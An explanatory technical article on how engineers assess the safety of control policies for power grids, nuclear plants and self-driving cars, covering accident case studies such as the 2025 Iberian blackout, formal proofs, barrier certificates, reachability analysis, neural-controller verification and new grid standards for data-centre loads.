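# Assessing the safety of control policies for power grids, power plants and autonomous vehicles with learned models

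## What a safety assessment of a control policy has to show

A control policy is the rule that maps what a controller observes about a physical system to the controller's next action. An engineer may write the rule, as a formula or as a procedure for human operators, or a computer may learn it from data. Power grids, power plants and self-driving vehicles all run under such rules. They are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes together with the computers that control them, and a bad action can kill people or cut off a country's electricity. Assessing a policy's safety means working out, preferably before anyone relies on it, whether the system can get into a dangerous condition while the policy is controlling it.

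Judging the actions one at a time does not settle this, because the policy and the system form a closed loop. Every action changes the system, and the changed system supplies the next observation. In symbols, with t counting the time steps:

a(t) = π(s(t)), s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

Here s is the state, the list of numbers that describes the system's condition; a is the action; π is the policy; f is the physics that turns one state into the next; and w is the environment, everything outside the controlled system that affects it. The unsafe set consists of the states that must never occur. A real policy works from imperfect measurements of s, which adds to the difficulty.

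| | State | Action | Environment | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Voltage at each node, frequency | Change a generator's output, switch equipment in or out | Demand, sun and wind, neighbouring grids | Voltage or frequency beyond its limit |
| Power plant | Reactor power, coolant pressure; in a fuel-fired plant, boiler temperature | Move control rods, open a valve, start a pump | Electricity demand, cooling-water temperature | Fuel or boiler tubes hotter than they can withstand |
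| Vehicle | Gap to the car ahead, both speeds | Brake, accelerate, steer | Other road users, road surface | A gap of zero |

Calling a control policy safe has no meaning until someone states what the environment may do. For example, a car follows another at a distance of 30 metres, both moving at 20 m/s. The follower's policy reacts to the leader's braking after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader brakes at 7 m/s², the follower stops with about 5 metres to spare, but if the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the follower hits it, even though the policy and the starting state are the same. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about collisions with pedestrians, where the assessment has to cover both the vehicle and the pedestrian because the requirement concerns them together.

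### Three accidents

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, describes this as the first blackout on the European system caused by overvoltage. One of several interacting causes was a simple control rule for reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing net work. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the local voltage down. Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse, their absorption fell by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), according to *The Iberian Blackout*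 (Albustami and Taha, 2025). The voltage rose, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and another 165 MVAr of absorption. More plants then disconnected, each raising the voltage for the rest, and within 24 seconds of the Granada trip Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that it was built mainly for shortages of generation, and that disconnecting customers raises the voltage further.

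Operators' studies had shown beforehand that the grid was secure. In a routine security assessment, grid operators check that the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one line, generator or other element. They call this the N-1 criterion. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the system met it in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning, and the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2026) points out that the panel's report records the same result. Red Eléctrica also counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generators that day, which would make it at least an N-9 event. In an earlier statement, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that it always assumed in its daily calculations that every generator met its obligations. Several conventional power stations did not meet their obligation to adjust reactive power to the voltage. Red Eléctrica has an interest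 in blaming the generators, but the panel also found that some of them diverged from the requirements.

Even with compliant generators, the N-1 check did not account for the relays that disconnected the plants. Albustami and Taha explain that the check computes the voltages at which the transmission network settles after each listed event, while the relays measure the voltage inside the plant or behind its transformer and can act within a fraction of a second. At Granada the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, well below the Spanish limit of 435. The grid had therefore reached a state for which nobody had assessed the fixed power factor rule, with transmission voltages inside their limits, almost no margin left at the relays, and output falling fast. Albustami and Taha built an assessment that accounts for the relays. On a simulated grid with the same weaknesses,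 it flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous before the fall happened. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events they tried, including every one that set off further trips in simulation. However, they had the considerable advantage of designing it with knowledge of how the blackout had unfolded.

There had also been warning signs on the real grid. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, identifies voltage instability during the preceding week. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes voltages entering the emergency range at many places that morning, with fewer voltage-controlling units scheduled than on any other day recorded in 2025. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th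 of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, maintains that nothing significant happened before noon. The power companies and the operator have opposite interests in this dispute. But the operator did know about the weakness in the rule for renewables and, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, human operators carried out the control policy, and on 28 March 1979 a rule from their training failed. The rule was never to let the pressurizer fill with water. The pressurizer is a tank partly filled with water, and the steam above the water keeps the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit steady. That morning a relief valve at the top of the tank opened and failed to close, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically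 and forced in fresh water. The operators saw the level in the pressurizer rise, concluded that the circuit held too much water, and within minutes cut back the emergency flow. In most conditions they would have been right, but when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the level there can rise while the reactor is losing water. About half of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded in October 1979 that the event would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also found that the industry had concentrated its analyses on large pipe breaks and neglected small leaks. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, and an engineer at the company that built both reactors had asked in writing for clearer instructions, but nobody sent any to Three Mile Island.

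On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it did not predict that she was walking into the vehicle's path. Uber's engineers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the policy then delayed braking for one second, and if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, it only sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. The Board gave the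 probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risk among the contributing factors. The safety driver was the last safeguard in that vehicle, and companies have since had to recall driverless taxis that operate without one.

### Why a good average is not enough

All of these rules worked on ordinary days. Spanish renewable plants normally ran at a fixed power factor, a full pressurizer is a real hazard, and a car that brakes for every false alarm is dangerous. A long record of good performance consists mostly of ordinary days, so it can contain almost no information about the unusual conditions in which a rule fails.

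In reinforcement learning, the problem arises during training itself. A computer tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that such training tends to combine performance and safety into one reward, which accounts for safety only on average. Suppose a trip earns 10 points if the car drives cautiously and 11 if it drives fast, and a crash loses 1,000 points. A cautious policy that never crashes averages 10. A fast policy that crashes once in 2,000 trips averages about 10.5, so training favors the policy that crashes. A larger penalty would reverse the order in this example, but training would still trade crashes against speed instead of limiting how often they happen. No penalty has any effect on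 a crash that never occurs in training. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million trips and training covers a hundred thousand, training will most likely never include it.

A common refinement separates safety costs from the reward and limits their expected sum. Ma and colleagues object that this still limits only an average, and that safety does not add up over time as these costs do. For example, an hour of perfect voltage does not make up for one second at a voltage that destroys equipment.

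### The claim, and three kinds of evidence for it

What an assessment has to establish is a claim of this form: from these starting states, under this policy and in this environment, the system stays out of the unsafe set for a time T. In the strict version it does so always, for every starting state in a given set and for everything the environment may do. In the probabilistic version it does so with at least a stated probability. Ma and colleagues write the condition as

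Pr[ s(t) is safe for every t from 0 to K ] ≥ 1 − ζ

where K is the number of time steps and ζ is the risk that someone has decided to tolerate. The left-hand side is the safety probability. It refers to the whole run and not to a single step, and the difference is large. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe at each step, independently of the others, has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps.

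A safety assessment has to state every part of its claim, because a mistake in any part can lead to an accident. The Spanish calculations assumed that generators would follow the rules. The analyses behind the training at Three Mile Island included little about small leaks, and Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

Evidence for such a claim can be a proof, a statistical guarantee or a test result. People often use the word "verified" for all of them.

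A proof starts from equations that describe the system and covers every behaviour those equations allow, including behaviour nobody has observed. Common tools include barrier certificates and reachable sets. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that verification determines whether a system without randomness meets the requirement, and computes or bounds the probability that a random system meets it. A proof can therefore support the probabilistic claim as well as the strict one. However, its conclusion may not hold for the real plant if the plant behaves differently from the equations.

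A statistical guarantee is an inference from a finite number of observed runs to unobserved ones. Suppose a policy completes 3,000 runs without a failure, and the runs are independent draws from the conditions it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent. We can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Quoting this bound without the confidence level overstates the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, that is, when the conditions in use differ from those that produced the data.

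A test result records what happened in the scenarios someone ran. One failure refutes the claim that the system is always safe, but a pass is weaker evidence. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows as further sampling finds no failure, but that covering a system whose workings are unknown completely may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. If engineers picked the scenarios by hand, as they do when they list contingencies, the share that passed is not a probability. The N-1 check, which operators run on a model of the grid, is a test in this sense. The evidence for the method that Albustami and Taha propose also comes from tests. The method declared 122 events across four benchmark grids free of further trips, and none of the 122 led to further trips in detailed simulation. Albustami and Taha state that the simulations used the same underlying models as the method,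 and that a comparison with field measurements remains to be done.

### Where the model comes from

Both the proof and most of the tests need a model, which predicts the next state from the present one. A derived model consists of equations that engineers work out from physics and engineering data. The equations might describe how a generator's rotor speeds up when demand falls, how heat moves from fuel to coolant, or how a car of a certain mass slows on a certain surface. A learned model is fitted to recorded or simulated data. Ma and colleagues, for example, train a neural network to predict how the system will respond to each action, without writing down the system's physics.

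Classical safety assessment relies on derived models. According to Samari and colleagues, these models are often unavailable, and those that exist tend to be either so simplified that they leave things out or too complex to use. Researchers have responded in four ways. Some still derive models, and try to make the derivation less laborious and the equations good enough to support a proof. Others learn a model from data and verify the policy on it, and must then bound the difference between the learned model and the real system. A third group certifies safety directly from recorded behaviour, without a model, and has to show that its conclusions hold for behaviour outside the record. A fourth group searches for scenarios in which the policy fails and estimates how often they would occur. Corso and colleagues consider this often the only feasible approach for large, complex systems.

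## Proving safety on a model derived from physics

The strongest argument for deriving a model from physics is that a proof about it covers every case the equations allow. No number of tests can do this, because speeds, distances and voltages vary continuously and each test covers only one combination of them. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that even a disturbance with only a 5 per cent chance of occurring cannot safely be ignored, since it might still occur at some point in a long drive. A proof also shows why a policy is safe, so engineers know what they can change without making it unsafe.

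### A car and a fixed obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its policy makes a decision at least every 0.5 seconds, and its brakes slow it by 6 m/s². If the policy has just decided to hold the speed, the car may travel another 10 metres before it starts to brake, and braking takes a further 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. The car therefore needs 43.3 metres to stop. For any speed v, reaction time ε and braking deceleration b, the stopping distance is

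d(v) = εv + v²/2b

The policy holds the speed only if the gap to the obstacle is larger than d(v), and otherwise brakes. The proof that this car never hits the obstacle relies on the gap staying larger than v²/2b, the distance needed for braking alone. Assume that it is larger at the start. Holding the speed shortens the gap by at most εv before the next decision, and the policy holds the speed only when the gap exceeds v²/2b by more than εv, so the gap is still larger than v²/2b afterwards. During braking, the gap and v²/2b both shrink by v metres per second, so the difference between them does not change. The gap therefore stays larger than v²/2b however long the car drives, and never reaches zero.

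The formula also shows what the safety depends on. On a surface where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the same car needs 76.7 metres, so a policy that still assumes 6 m/s² is no longer safe. A more general version, for a car that may also accelerate as it approaches a stop sign, comes from Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their car may accelerate at a rate A only if

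2b × gap ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

With A = 0, this gives the stopping distance above. With A = 2 m/s², the car needs a gap of 47 metres, because it would be going faster when it began to brake.

### Reachable sets

That proof required someone to find the right condition, whereas reachability analysis is more mechanical. It takes the set of all possible starting states and computes the set of states the closed loop can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe for the time they cover.

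The exact sets soon become too complicated to handle, so tools enclose each one in a simpler shape, called an over-approximation. If the car starts with a gap of 45 to 47 metres and a speed of 19 to 20 m/s, then half a second later, without braking, the gap is between 35 and 37.5 metres. The box formed by these two ranges includes a gap of 35 metres at 19 m/s, but a car at that speed would still have a gap of at least 35.5 metres. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, no run of the model reaches that set. If they do overlap, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that cannot occur. Each over-approximation is also the starting point for the next, so the excess can grow.

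In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) applied the method to an emergency-braking controller, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their model combined the equations of motion, in steps of a fifteenth of a second, with another small network that converts braking force into deceleration. At each step they passed the set of possible gaps and speeds through the controller, layer by layer, to get the set of possible braking commands, and then applied the equations of motion. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it can split a set in two, and the number of pieces grows. Computing 50 steps exactly took 831 seconds. Enclosing all the pieces in a single box after every step took 104 seconds and gave almost the same result. Earlier methods did not track which command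 belonged to which speed, and their enclosures became too large to use after two steps.

Tran and colleagues then raised the starting speed until they could no longer prove safety. They could verify the controller up to 26 m/s from 90 to 100 metres away, but only up to 15 m/s from 50 to 60 metres. They estimate that full braking stops the car from 26 m/s in about 27 metres, so the brakes could prevent a collision at speeds far above the verified ones.

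### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed length of time. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time, and nobody has to compute the runs. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions, written here with the policy π, the physics f and the environment w:

- B(s) < 0 for every starting state s
- B(s) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state s
- B(f(s, π(s), w)) ≤ B(s) for every state s and everything w that the environment may do

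These conditions imply safety because B starts below zero and no step can raise it, while B is zero or more in every unsafe state. In a continuous-time model, the third condition instead requires that the rate of change of B never be positive.

For the car, take the moment when the policy last decides to hold the speed. Let g be the gap and r the time left until braking begins. A suitable function is

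B = rv + v²/2b − g

As r runs down, the first term and the gap shrink at the same rate. During braking, the second term and the gap shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant throughout the stop. At 20 m/s with r at half a second, B starts below zero if the gap is larger than 43.3 metres. A collision would require B to be zero or more, so no collision occurs.

For more complicated systems, engineers usually fix a form for B, such as a polynomial, and let a computer search for coefficients that meet the conditions. Samari and colleagues point out that a failed search does not show whether the system is safe. They also describe a relaxed version that makes a certificate easier to find. In this version, B may rise by a limited amount on some steps, as long as it is no higher at the end of any k consecutive steps than at the start. For random systems, related certificates bound the probability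 of reaching the unsafe set.

### Finite abstractions

Another approach replaces the continuous system with a finite one that a computer can check exhaustively. Engineers divide the range of each state variable into intervals, which cuts the state space into cells. For each cell, they use the equations to list every cell the system could enter next under the policy, whatever the environment does. The computer first marks all cells that contain unsafe states. It then marks every cell from which the system could enter a marked cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more to mark. The system can never reach an unsafe state from a cell that is still unmarked.

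As with reachable sets, the list of next cells may include some that the real equations rule out, so a marked cell may actually be safe. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction sound if success on it carries over to the original system, and complete if failure carries over as well.

The main difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the gap and speed of one car give 10,000 cells, while a small drone with 12 state variables would give 10²⁴. Engineers can first replace the equations with a smaller set that behaves almost identically, but they must then bound the difference between the two. Barrier certificates are appealing in large part because they don't require cells.

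### ACAS X

Researchers have applied such proofs to some real controllers. Many of these proofs use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover in which the user describes a system as a program that combines software decisions with differential equations. The tool checks every step of a proof that the program cannot reach an unsafe state. No algorithm can find all such proofs, so a person usually has to guide the tool. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications.

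The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent near-collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb or descend at a certain rate, or not to. It selects the advice from a precomputed table with 29,212,664 regions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, considered a direct proof about this table intractable. Instead they worked out, for each piece of advice, which positions of the other aircraft pose no danger of a near-collision if the pilot follows the advice.

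If ACAS X advises a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the pilot can comply in infinitely many ways. The lowest permitted path is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the least that the specification assumes, and then climb at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Every other permitted path lies above this one, so if the other aircraft stays below or to the side of the protected zone around the lowest path, it is clear of all the others as well. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X. They then extended the model to pilots who react late and to advice that is safe only if ACAS X corrects it in time.

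When they compared their safe regions with the then-current version of ACAS X, they found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. The designers of ACAS X had to balance safety against needless alarms, which pilots would not accept, and the proof showed where the designers had given up some safety. The proof did not establish that ACAS X as a whole is safe.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive an explicit formula for the safe region automatically. Researchers can also reuse a finished proof, as in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), where the proof for the original description of the safe region carries over easily to an explicit description.

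A more serious weakness was the assumption that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, from a safe starting position, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision whatever the other does. The proof still requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because a pilot cannot be sure of evading a more agile aircraft. All these proofs assume that the designer knows what the other agents might do and has accurate equations of motion.

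### Neural-network controllers

A neural network contains no readable rule like "brake if the gap is below the safe distance for the current speed", but a proof of which actions are safe can still be used to check the network's actions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car that follows another in one lane of a highway. They first proved which accelerations are safe, for trips of any length and for any values of the speed limit, braking power and reaction time. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds. They then used a second tool to look for every state in which a collision is still avoidable but the network chooses an action outside the safe range. If there were no such states, the network could never cause a collision in the model.

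The researchers could not use the networks that came with the case study, because the "brake" command in those networks only lowered a target speed. A car going 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to it by speeding up to 15 m/s. They trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly. The search found nearly 15,000 regions of states in which the new network chose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. They produced 3,593 crashes when the car ahead braked hard, which it had almost never done in training.

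Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic that often braked hard. It completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash, but verification found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of those, the following car crashed even under full braking, which the theorem rules out. These 40 crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse.

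Other tools compute reachable sets for a network and its physical system automatically, over a fixed time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four of them on 12 standard problems, including these:

| Problem | Controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control when the car ahead slows down | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
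| Drone with 12 state variables, climbing to a set height | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | Two tools proved it correct, in 33 s and 58 minutes; a third succeeded only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide |
| Simplified version of ACAS X | 9 networks, each with 5 layers of 20 neurons | 10 s | Proved safe for an aircraft initially descending at 19.5 feet per second; near-collisions found at 25.5 and above |
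| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 s | No tool proved it safe for all the starting states |

These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no physical system in the competition has more than 12 state variables. In the docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosures grew too large to be useful. The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although one tool cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Even verifying a network without a physical system remains an open problem, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

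The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of neighbouring states instead of single points. Small details of the model can also change the result. One of the four tools models the network as updating its action continuously, although the problems specify updates at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, this tool found a violation, while the other three proved that the controller meets the requirement.

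### Listed contingencies and design-basis accidents

Power grids and nuclear plants have far more state variables than these problems. Their engineers also use derived models, but mostly to simulate selected cases. For the N-1 check, software starts from the present or forecast state of the grid and solves the network equations once for each element that might fail. For some events, engineers also simulate the first seconds with differential equations for the generators' rotors and controls. Each simulation covers one starting state and one event. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses but almost 50 million pairs, so operators can check only some of the combined failures.

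The designers of a nuclear plant must show that it can withstand a set of "design-basis accidents", such as a break in the largest coolant pipe. Analysts simulate each accident with equations for heat and coolant flow. They add pessimistic assumptions, for instance that the plant loses outside power at the same moment and that one safety component fails. The results must stay within fixed limits. For example, the long-standing US limit on the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel after a loss of coolant is 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

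Both practices rely on engineers' judgement that the cases they select are at least as bad as those they leave out. That judgement failed before the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers had treated a large pipe break as the worse case because it drains the cooling circuit faster than a stuck valve does, but the stuck valve misled the operators. The proof for ACAS X also reduces infinitely many cases to a single worst one, but a theorem prover checks that no other case is worse.

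## When the model is too laborious to derive or the environment is unknown

A theorem prover can confirm that engineers have found the worst case, but only after someone has written down the equations. Sometimes engineers know the physics in principle, but the model is too large to use, too expensive to build, or kept secret by a manufacturer. More computing power, more money or a regulator's order to disclose the model could solve these problems. In other cases the environment is unknown, and engineers can't write an equation for when a pedestrian will step off the kerb or what other drivers will do. People often describe both situations as "having no model", although they need different remedies.

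### Equations that exist but cannot be used

Solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. An inverter's response to a short circuit depends on its software, whereas a conventional generator's depends largely on its rotor and windings, which engineers can measure. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that most installed inverters track the grid's voltage within milliseconds, and that some respond to a disturbance by cutting their output, pausing or disconnecting. Manufacturers usually treat the software as a trade secret, so grid planners get either a generic model with adjustable settings or compiled code. They can run the compiled code in simulations, but they can't read it to get the equations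 they would need for a proof.

The equations for gas flow, radiation and chemical reactions in a coal-fired boiler are in textbooks, but nobody can solve them in full detail for every state that a control policy might bring about. The eddies that mix fuel with air range from metres down to a millimetre or less, and a furnace 15 metres square and 50 metres high contains about 10¹³ cubic millimetres. Engineers therefore average over the eddies and fit coefficients to measurements. The right coefficients change when the plant burns a different coal or ash builds up on the boiler tubes.

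Whoever trained a neural-network controller has its exact equations, but these can have too many cases to work through one by one. Each neuron in a network like the emergency-braking controller is either "on" or "off", so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own formula. There are about 4 billion combinations for 32 neurons and about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512. Most of them can never occur, and verification tools can handle networks of this size only because they rule out large groups of combinations at once. For a network that steers from camera images, part of the environment is also unknown, because nobody has an equation for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

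Growth is similar for methods that divide the state space into cells. The table assumes ten cells per variable and a computer that checks a million cells per second.

| State variables | Cells | Time to check each cell once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 12 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Ten cells per variable is also coarse. If they cover voltages from 380 to 440 kilovolts, each cell is 6 kilovolts wide. The size of a barrier certificate grows more slowly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients in four variables and 10,626 in twenty, which a computer can handle, but about 42 billion in a thousand.

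Dividing the system into parts sometimes helps. Twenty variables split into five groups of four need only 50,000 cells, as long as the check on each group allows for every effect the other groups could have on it. This works well when the groups hardly affect one another, but the effects are strong during a grid disturbance, when each plant that disconnects changes the voltage at the next. To keep the groups separate, engineers would have to assume that the voltages stay within limits, which is roughly what they wanted to prove.

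### What grid models have missed

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines in southern California, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation dropped out. The grid's frequency had hardly changed, but many inverters miscalculated it because the short circuits had distorted the voltage wave. Planners' simulations could not have predicted this because they represented only the voltage's size and angle, not the shape of its wave. Faults near Odessa, Texas, cut solar generation by about 1,100 megawatts on 9 May 2021 and about 1,700 megawatts on 4 June 2022. After these events, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid standards, again found that the models had left out causes of the disconnections. By 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could list twelve NERC reports on how plants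 with inverters behave in disturbances.

Large consumers can also disconnect from the grid suddenly. On 22 July 2026 at 07:56, a conductor came loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the grid operator PJM's account and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. The protection system worked as designed and cleared the fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts nevertheless switched to their backup supplies within half a minute, and others drawing 1,099 megawatts followed about a minute later. Demand in Dominion's area fell by a net 3,869 megawatts, or 22 per cent. The loss of the first group raised the voltage, which caused the second to disconnect, much as successive disconnections had raised the voltage in Spain. Operators brought the imbalance back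 within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious damage.

Each data centre had done what its owner wanted. An engineer who designs data centres' power systems writes in POWER Magazine that such a switch to batteries is a clean success from inside the building. But the same fault reached all the buildings at once. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes the disconnection as unexpected, although the same area had lost about 1,500 megawatts on 10 July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025. Neither account mentions a simulation that had predicted a different outcome, so the event is better evidence that models were missing than that they were wrong.

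Evidence that the models were missing had come out earlier that year. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, reported that grid companies generally lacked sufficient methods for dealing with the risks from computational loads (data centres and cryptocurrency mines). NERC urged planners to look for single faults that could make many such loads drop out together, and to add these to the events they simulate. MRO, a regional body that works with NERC, adds in *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* that few recordings exist of how these loads behave in disturbances.

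According to NERC's review of the 2024 event, the backup systems at many of the data centres counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, they moved the load to backup and left it there until someone reconnected it by hand. When a line fails, automatic equipment tries to switch it back on, and if the fault is still there, every attempt causes another dip. A grid model could represent every line and generator correctly and still miss this loss of load, because the rule was a setting inside the customers' equipment. In July 2026 the first large loss also came after several attempts to restore the line, which would fit such a counter, but PJM has so far said only that the data centres' sensitivity to voltage was the likely cause.

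### The standards for computational loads

Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for these loads. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 16 July 2026), set a deadline of 31 December for the first standards and asked for a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The first standards passed their final ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). They apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. In August, the utility engineer Thomas Brinckman wrote in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (2026) that he expected approval in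 the first quarter of 2027.

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises what the August drafts would require of owners:

- **CLO-001, on modelling:** data for simulating the site in steady operation, during disturbances and during short circuits. The data must include the settings that decide when the site disconnects, whether it stays connected through a disturbance and how it recovers, along with the share of computing equipment and its expected use. Owners would update the data at least every 13 months and after significant changes.
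- **CLO-002, on operation:** whatever data grid operators specify for their forecasts and real-time assessments. Owners would also have to follow operators' instructions.
- **CLO-003, on recording:** logs of circuit-breaker operations, and synchronised recordings of faults and slower disturbances on all three phases where the site connects. Whoever owns the main transformer would install the fault and disturbance recorders.

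In a May alert, NERC asked planners to collect more detailed information, with no penalties for ignoring the request. This information included the settings of backup supplies, the voltage and delay at which a site reconnects, how fast its demand can rise or fall, and separate figures for computing and cooling. Cooling runs on motors, which respond to a voltage dip differently from servers.

The first standards would tell planners more about when data centres disconnect, but would not stop them from disconnecting. Wharton expects that in 2027 NERC will set minimum requirements for staying connected. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that PJM filed its own proposed requirements on 16 November. New sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to show that they can stay connected through defined voltage and frequency disturbances,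 and existing sites would have a year to comply. If the sites comply, planners can assume that none of them will disconnect during such a disturbance, and will need far less detail about each one. But the Spanish operator had also assumed that generators met their obligations.

### What no equation covers

Better disclosure from data centres helps only with facts their owners can look up, such as the voltage at which a site disconnects. The owners cannot derive how much computing their customers will want next year, or at what hour an AI company will start a large training run. Demand on a grid is the sum of many such decisions and has no law of motion comparable to that of a generator's rotor, so operators forecast it from past demand, the calendar and the weather.

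Physics limits how other vehicles can move, but it does not determine what their drivers will choose to do. A policy that had to be safe against every physically possible manoeuvre could never pass oncoming traffic. Suppose a self-driving car meets an oncoming car on a two-lane road, with both going 20 m/s and two metres between their paths. If the other driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², that car covers the two metres in one second, while the gap between the cars shrinks by 40 metres. Any useful safety proof must therefore assume that other drivers will usually not swerve like this, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from observing drivers.

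In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed explicit assumptions about reasonable behaviour, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. If all road users followed the proposed rules, there would be no collisions. If someone breaks them, the rules guarantee only that the self-driving car does not cause the accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it stays out of the unsafe set.

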